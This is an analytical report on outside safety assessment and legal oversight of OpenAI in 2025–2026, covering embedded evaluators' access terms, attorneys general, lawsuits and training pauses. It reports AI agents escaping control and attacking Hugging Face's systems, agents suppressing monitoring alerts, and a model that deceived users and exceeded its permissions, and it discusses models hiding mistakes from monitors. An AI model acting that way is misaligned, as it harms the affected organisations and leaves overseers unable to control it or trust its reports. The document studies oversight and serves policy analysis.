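Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo gets relevant code, training data and records, and can question intermediate versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to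 assess AI safety*.

OpenAI also decides which employees may talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what an employee said unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true.

Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that her team switched off part of a monitoring system for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer had said.

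Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning. It will also see selected internal tests, many records of earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce can ask for more and will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

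Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce first takes any disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, and can escalate it to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. This committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a model's release, and will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

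Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots and the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI did not mention that promise and presented the pilots as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, which are weaker. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the staff's internal Slack messages.

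OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details. If that second round brings wider access, the first will look like a sensible trial, although Altman did not mention a trial when he made his promise in September.

### Does OpenAI have a veto over findings?

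OpenAI has no general power to stop Transluce or Apollo from publishing unfavourable conclusions about released models. Transluce controls its own report, and OpenAI may not redact Apollo's findings simply because they are unfavourable. Critics who say that OpenAI has a veto over its assessors' findings are therefore only partly right.

Internal-only models are an exception, because Transluce cannot publish any results about them. If the team found that an internal model hid its mistakes from OpenAI's staff much more often than the released version did, Transluce could tell the public about the released version, but only the committee would receive the more serious result. This restriction is the closest thing to a veto in the published terms, and it covers the models outsiders know least about.

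The attestation rule works more like a veto over evidence. It has a legitimate purpose, because employees may be mistaken or repeating rumours, and the company should have a chance to correct them. But OpenAI has an interest in the outcome. An outside referee who could see both sides' evidence would protect the company from errors without letting it decide how much weight to give its own employees' testimony.

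Redactions can also weaken a finding without removing it. The conclusion "OpenAI's tests miss many cases of deception" is much less useful if readers cannot see how many cases there were or what kind. Apollo and Transluce can both say that redactions affected their work, which lets readers discount the report, but readers still cannot tell whether the missing evidence would have strengthened or weakened the conclusion.

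### How a company can manage its assessor

An overseer manages a company if it leaves the company only one acceptable way to respond to a finding. The same test applies to how much freedom a company leaves an assessor to investigate a question. Someone who can choose the question, the records and the people to interview is assessing. The more of these choices the company makes, the more the assessor resembles a contractor carrying out the company's inspection plan.

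By this measure, METR has the most freedom of the four evaluators at OpenAI. The agreement specifies the training run, but METR decides what to look for in it and can change direction as results come in. Apollo's four claims are fixed in advance, and OpenAI picks the people. Transluce will judge internal tests that OpenAI has selected, and a weak test is less likely to be noticed if OpenAI leaves it out.

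OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff. It has good reason to screen people who will handle valuable secrets, and a conflict-of-interest check can protect the assessment too. But an assessor that has to submit names for approval may stop proposing its most difficult staff. OpenAI could reduce this effect by giving a written reason for each rejection and letting Transluce publish the number of rejections.

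Financial auditors can resist such restrictions more effectively, because a company that limits their access can lose the audit opinion its investors expect. If an embedded evaluator withdrew, OpenAI would lose only a voluntary report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI assessment group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

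Losing a developer's cooperation would hurt some evaluators less financially than others. METR takes no fee for its assessments, and in August it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its finances could withstand the loss of OpenAI's cooperation, but it would find it hard to study the most advanced models without that cooperation.

OpenAI's four pilots concern models, training and monitoring, and none is mainly about staffing, workloads or how managers respond to warnings. An assessor could find out how often OpenAI's monitors miss something without learning whether the monitoring team has enough people. The three dismissals raised questions about whether employees can speak freely, but no assessor is assigned to answer them.

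### When an assessor works for the company

Goodfire's assignment raises the opposite concern. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor OpenAI's training runs, help debug them and analyse the resulting models' alignment, meaning how well they behave as their developers intend. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

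Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire is independent, but OpenAI may make another offer, which gives Goodfire an unusual reason to stay on good terms with it.

Suppose Goodfire finds a pattern inside a model that appears whenever the model hides a mistake, and OpenAI's engineers change the training to remove the pattern. In the spring, OpenAI asks Goodfire whether the new model is honest. Goodfire would face the self-review threat, because it would be judging a method it had helped create. If the model had only learned to hide mistakes in a way that Goodfire's method could not detect, Goodfire would be the assessor least likely to notice.

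The rules for financial auditors would bar Goodfire from both helping OpenAI with training and independently assessing the result, because watching training runs and helping debug them comes close to the ongoing monitoring those rules forbid. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, so hiring it is still reasonable. The problem would arise if OpenAI later counted that work as one of the independent assessments it had promised under the Accord. A simple solution is for Goodfire to help build the method and for someone else, such as Apollo, to test the result.

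METR's repeated work on OpenAI's monitoring is easier to defend. In the summer, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses in it, and OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, so another test would be useful. METR would be judging OpenAI's work rather than its own, as long as OpenAI designed the fixes itself.

### Secrets, security and candour

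The companies have real reason to fear leaks. A model's design can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and an evaluator may work at two rival companies in the same year, as METR already does. METR also had two security incidents earlier in 2026, when attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a small nonprofit holding secrets from several leading developers is an attractive target.

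Evaluators can reduce the danger. To protect confidential material, METR (2026) says it monitors its systems for signs of stolen accounts and unauthorised access, escalates any alert that remains unresolved for 12 hours, and runs security tests and audits at least once a year. Working on the company's devices, as Transluce will, also keeps most of the material in the building. None of these precautions limits what the evaluator may conclude.

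Other precautions would do more damage to the assessment. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having their own staff observe embedded teams, and stopping evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. Applying the second rule to individuals would do fairly little harm, since METR could send different people to each company, but applying it to whole organisations would make them much less useful. Apollo Research argues that an outside group can build expertise in detecting deceptive models and spread the effort across several developers, which it could not do if it could work for only one at a time.

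Observing evaluators at work can reveal their tests to the developer, a problem that the companies seem to have discussed less. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that an evaluator may need to keep its test questions secret. If OpenAI's staff saw Apollo's tests before Apollo had finished, the company could train a model to pass them, perhaps without meaning to. An evaluator who works under observation on borrowed equipment has little way to prevent this.

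Model architecture is the hardest case because it is both a valuable secret and evidence about risk. Korbak and Balesni worried about designs that let a model reason for longer without writing down its steps. Anthropic does not let METR see architecture, so METR would have to study such a change indirectly, for example by testing how often a model's written reasoning mentions something that clearly affected its answer. Indirect study may be enough to show that a model has become harder to monitor, but it is less likely to show why, or whether the next version will be worse.

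Approved lists of employees pose a similar trade-off. A list limits the number of people who might reveal a secret, and after the dismissals, the employees on it can also be sure that OpenAI wants them to talk. But managers tend to nominate people they trust, and the most useful witness may be an engineer who annoys them. Apollo's evaluators must also tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with anyone who is not on the list, so an employee who wants to complain about a manager may decide not to approach them.

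In October, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately. OpenAI could accept this and still protect its designs by giving everyone a short list of forbidden subjects, rather than restricting which staff the evaluators may interview. Anthropic has taken roughly that approach with METR. An engineer there can tell METR, without asking permission, that a launch was rushed, as long as she does not explain how the model works.

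### Have evaluators asked for power over decisions?

None of these organisations has publicly asked to approve a release, stop a training run or choose a company's managers. The Forum's five conditions concern independence, access, publication and protection from retaliation. METR's October proposal concerned interviews, timely publication and openness about limits, and Apollo's case for employee-level access is about evidence. They want to obtain the information they need, rather than only observe what the company shows them, and to state their findings freely. They have not asked to go beyond step 3 on the scale of intervention.

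Greenblatt came closer to a management question when, as chief scientist at Redwood, he drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid model designs that conceal a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel that included the company's chief scientist. OpenAI was free to ignore this advocacy. But Greenblatt now works for METR, which assesses OpenAI's models. If OpenAI adopts such a design and he helps to assess it, he will be judging a decision he publicly advised companies not to make. METR could assign the work to someone else or at least disclose his earlier position.

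Evaluators have practical reasons not to want more authority. A nonprofit that could halt a training run would share responsibility for every run it allowed, and would find it harder to report later that one had been dangerous. It would also need a legal mandate and some protection against lawsuits. The Forum wants conditions like its own to be codified and enforced, but these cover only the terms of access, so a company could comply with all five and still disregard the report.

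Direct access to a board is the strongest influence evaluators have sought. Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so the company's executives cannot withhold them from the people who oversee safety. If Transluce finds in January that OpenAI's tests fail to detect deception in an internal model, it can report everything to the committee but can disclose very little publicly. The committee will then have to decide how to respond to a danger that outsiders know too little about to question it.

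## Attorneys general, courts and decisions to halt AI development, October 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee still belongs to a nonprofit partly because two state attorneys general insisted on it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control over its business. Attorneys general supervise charities, so Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based, could both object. After long negotiations, OpenAI put the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

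### What the attorneys general secured

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out Bonta's terms. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In safety and security decisions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The committee oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. It can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.

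The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The agreement names Zico Kolter, who already held the post, as chair.

The states kept much less power for themselves. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations". OpenAI must also notify Bonta before it materially changes the committee's authority. He gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to certain structural changes, such as a new owner for the company, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review them. He has no similar right to have experts examine a training run. Jennings secured much the same structure, with advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware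 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The attorneys general therefore influenced who decides on safety at OpenAI and what those people may consider, but they do not make the decisions themselves. If the committee halts a release, it uses a power like step 6 on the scale of intervention, but from inside the organisation. The states remain near step 2. They were more intrusive when they set the committee's place and its first chair, because owners normally make such choices. But they did this once, as a condition of a change that OpenAI wanted, and then left the committee to its work.

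Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, who said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. Some evidence supports him. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition critical of the restructuring, calls this encouraging but points out that outsiders do not know when or why the committee acted.

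The coalition also found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help the committee's part-time members oversee the company. In September 2026 OpenAI had still not named a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which it had agreed to do within a year of the restructuring.

The committee's clearest power is over releases, so it would have been little use against the Hugging Face attack, in which most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The approval right may extend to training, but OpenAI has not published the contract. Outsiders also do not know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before July.

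### California's lawsuit

On 3 August 2026, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding transparency from OpenAI about the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

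Bonta sued the company and the Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he called the attack the predictable result of an "internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He alleged that OpenAI had broken its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also accused it of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is accurate, his office did not get the information it needed after a serious incident, despite the previous year's promise to provide it promptly.

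The lawsuit has two legal grounds. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled the public about its controls and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

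Bonta can win on either ground without proving that OpenAI had a bad culture. If OpenAI told the public that it watched its tests constantly and it did not, the statement may be unlawful whatever its managers valued. In the lawsuit, culture explains a violation without being one, much like a cross-cutting aspect in an American nuclear inspection. It could still affect the remedy, because a judge who blames a single misconfigured server has less reason to order broad changes than one who thinks managers routinely put speed first.

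The state pleads its facts "on information and belief", which means that it believes them but has not yet proved them.

| Allegation | Public evidence for it | What the state would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI accepts this, and outside investigators described the attack in detail | That OpenAI is legally responsible for what the agents did |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | The state says OpenAI told it so | How serious the cases were, since they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks |
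| OpenAI broke its own policies | OpenAI has acknowledged that monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on the July exercises | Which policy required them, and why the breach was unlawful or made a public statement misleading |
| A culture of growth over safety led to the attack | Staff linked suspicious activity to the exercises on 27 June but advised that stopping "was not required" | For a broad order, that pressure to grow influenced this advice and that it was not simply a misjudgement |

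OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and said that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. This weakens the claim that OpenAI's culture was the particular cause, although companies under the same competitive pressure may share the same fault. Pointing to other laboratories is a poor answer to the charge of misleading the public, because their failures do not make OpenAI's own statements accurate.

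### From a claim about culture to a court order

California is seeking injunctions, the return of money acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. They could be far higher if the judge counted each customer who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. Neither IBTimes UK nor the Associated Press reports that the state asked for a monitor or for particular changes to OpenAI's organisation.

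An injunction would affect how OpenAI runs its tests more than the money would. The order would have to name specific conduct, because a judge cannot usefully order managers to care more about safety. If the state proved that staff kept an exercise running after seeing agents communicate without permission, the judge could prohibit OpenAI from running hacking exercises on machines that can reach the internet. The judge could also require the engineer on call to stop an exercise when agents make unauthorised contact, and allow only someone outside the research team to restart it. The order could also require OpenAI to report each loss of control to the attorney general within 72 hours, and the judge could appoint a monitor to check the records.

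Under these orders, OpenAI would still choose its staff, software and research. The restart rule comes closest to step 7 because it specifies who inside the company makes a particular decision.

In an extreme case, a judge can appoint a receiver, who takes over all or part of an organisation. California's Unfair Competition Law expressly allows this. In 2005 a federal judge decided to put medical care in California's prisons under a receiver, after finding that a prisoner was dying needlessly about once a week and that the state had repeatedly failed to make improvements it had agreed to. The receivership lasted well over a decade. A receiver at OpenAI would have to make technical decisions that few people outside the largest AI companies are equipped to make, so a judge would probably try almost everything else first.

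Judges also have to write orders that people can follow. The Federal Trade Commission ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed about 9,300 patients' records through file-sharing software, to set up a reasonable data security programme. In *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the order was unenforceable because it did not tell LabMD what to stop doing. The court added that a judge who had to interpret the order at repeated hearings would end up managing the business. The decision does not bind California's courts, but an order to maintain "adequate safeguards" or a healthy safety culture would have the same defect.

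In *Rizzo v. Goode* (1976), the Supreme Court limited judges' power to reorganise an institution in response to lawbreaking by some of its members. A federal judge had found about 20 cases of police misconduct in Philadelphia and ordered city officials to write a better programme for handling complaints. The Supreme Court reversed the order, even though it was only at about step 4. The evidence did not connect the misconduct to any policy of the officials, and the court thought federal judges should be slow to supervise how a city runs its police. The concern about supervising city police gives a private company little protection, but the lack of a link to policy is more useful to OpenAI, since 80 incidents do not by themselves show that senior managers caused them.

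Judges normally grant injunctions only against harm that is likely to continue or recur, so OpenAI can also argue that it has already fixed the problem. On 18 November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it had restructured its internal systems to contain them. The state can answer that an agent got through OpenAI's internet restrictions in September, two months after the Hugging Face attack.

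A settlement could go further than a contested order, because a company can agree to terms that a judge would hesitate to impose. Bonta negotiated the Safety and Security Committee's powers in 2025, and he could try to extend them to training in the same way.

### Florida's request to halt development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a much broader order. He sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. On 28 September he asked a state judge to temporarily bar the company from developing any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Such a temporary injunction would take effect before trial, so the judge would have to decide on preliminary evidence.

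Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such an order, because Altman had called for slower development (Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). This overstates what Altman agreed to, because an order against one company, unlike a rule that slows the whole industry, would let its rivals catch up. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with Florida on industry-wide policies and had already paused training its most capable models (FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The judge had not ruled at the time of that report.

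Uthmeier's strongest argument is that harm from a loss of control might be irreversible. But the order as WLRN describes it does not identify the third party or the standard for approval. OpenAI could not know how to comply without both, and the LabMD order had the same problem. If the judge named an evaluator, a private body could veto all of OpenAI's development, a power that METR and the other embedded evaluators have not asked for. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure that the lawsuit had merit and noted that other commentators doubted it on free speech grounds.

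### Who should accept a safety case for training

On the day Uthmeier filed his motion, OpenAI proposed its own condition in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, like those of British offshore operators. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a reactor.

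*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to the decision to deploy a system. OpenAI would require a safety case earlier, which makes sense after an attack by agents it was still testing. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. The guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents do and a monitoring system that alerts someone on call and automatically pauses a run.

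Mowshowitz notes that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, who all work for OpenAI, would decide whether to approve a run. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold every veto. By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advanced to the next stage. An internal advisory group "may" review the results, and the Foundation's committee may oversee them.

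Suppose OpenAI argues that a run is safe because a monitor will detect any escape attempt and pause the run within a minute. Its evidence comes from a test with older agents, none of which tried to disable the monitor. A newer agent could plausibly do so, since OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Any of four bodies could reject the safety case.

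| Who refuses | What happens to the run | Main weakness of this arrangement | Does it cross from assessing into managing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's executives | They postpone it | They want the results of the run | The question does not arise, because managers are managing |
| The Foundation's committee | Directors overrule the executives | Part-time members depend on what executives tell them | No, because the committee is part of OpenAI |
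| An outside evaluator | It continues, unless the evaluator has a veto | OpenAI can end the relationship | Not by objecting, but a binding veto would |
| A regulator | It stops until the argument is good enough | The regulator needs scarce expertise and must work quickly | No, if it applies a published standard and OpenAI chooses the remedy |

An evaluator's veto counts as management and a regulator's as oversight, even though both stop the same run and leave OpenAI to decide whether to improve the monitor, add a second one or shrink the run. The difference is who stays responsible. A private evaluator has a veto only if OpenAI or a court gives it a share of the decision to train, and after an accident OpenAI could say that independent experts had approved the run. With a regulator, the law can state that the company remains responsible, set the grounds for refusal and provide an appeal.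 British offshore and nuclear regulators have worked roughly this way for decades.

A regulator could still end up managing a developer by rejecting every safety case except the one it wanted. The pace of AI training would also push it towards management. An oil platform changes slowly, but engineers may alter a training run every day, and a regulator that had to accept each change would soon be helping to run the project. It could instead accept a set of limits, such as no internet access and a minimum detection rate for the monitor, and let engineers change anything within them. Engineers would need a new safety case only to go beyond them.

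No American regulator has this power over AI training. On 9 September OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" (Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It has since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass shared capability thresholds, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments might have. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures it has published, so an enforcer would have to measure a company's models itself.

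### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

The companies themselves decided on the pauses of 2026. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in training reached a public chatbot. It then dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users more often than its predecessor in tests and had exceeded its permissions. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

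These decisions are evidence that a company will sometimes accept a delay without being ordered to. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether its rivals were applying comparable standards. Pressure from the states may have contributed to the August pause, which came about two weeks after the 15 states' demand. Florida's motion cannot have caused the September pause, because OpenAI announced that pause three days before the motion.

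A company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August without needing anyone outside the company to accept its new safeguards. Within a month, an agent had found another gap in its internet restrictions. This does not show that the restart was reckless, and the agent may have belonged to a different run. In September the company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the decision again depended on its own judgment.

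A judge who ordered a halt would need a better condition than that for lifting it, or the halt could drag on as the limit on Wells Fargo's growth did. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its sandboxes. An order could let training resume after a month of such tests without an escape. An outside evaluator could run some of the tests and publish the results without having to decide when training resumes.
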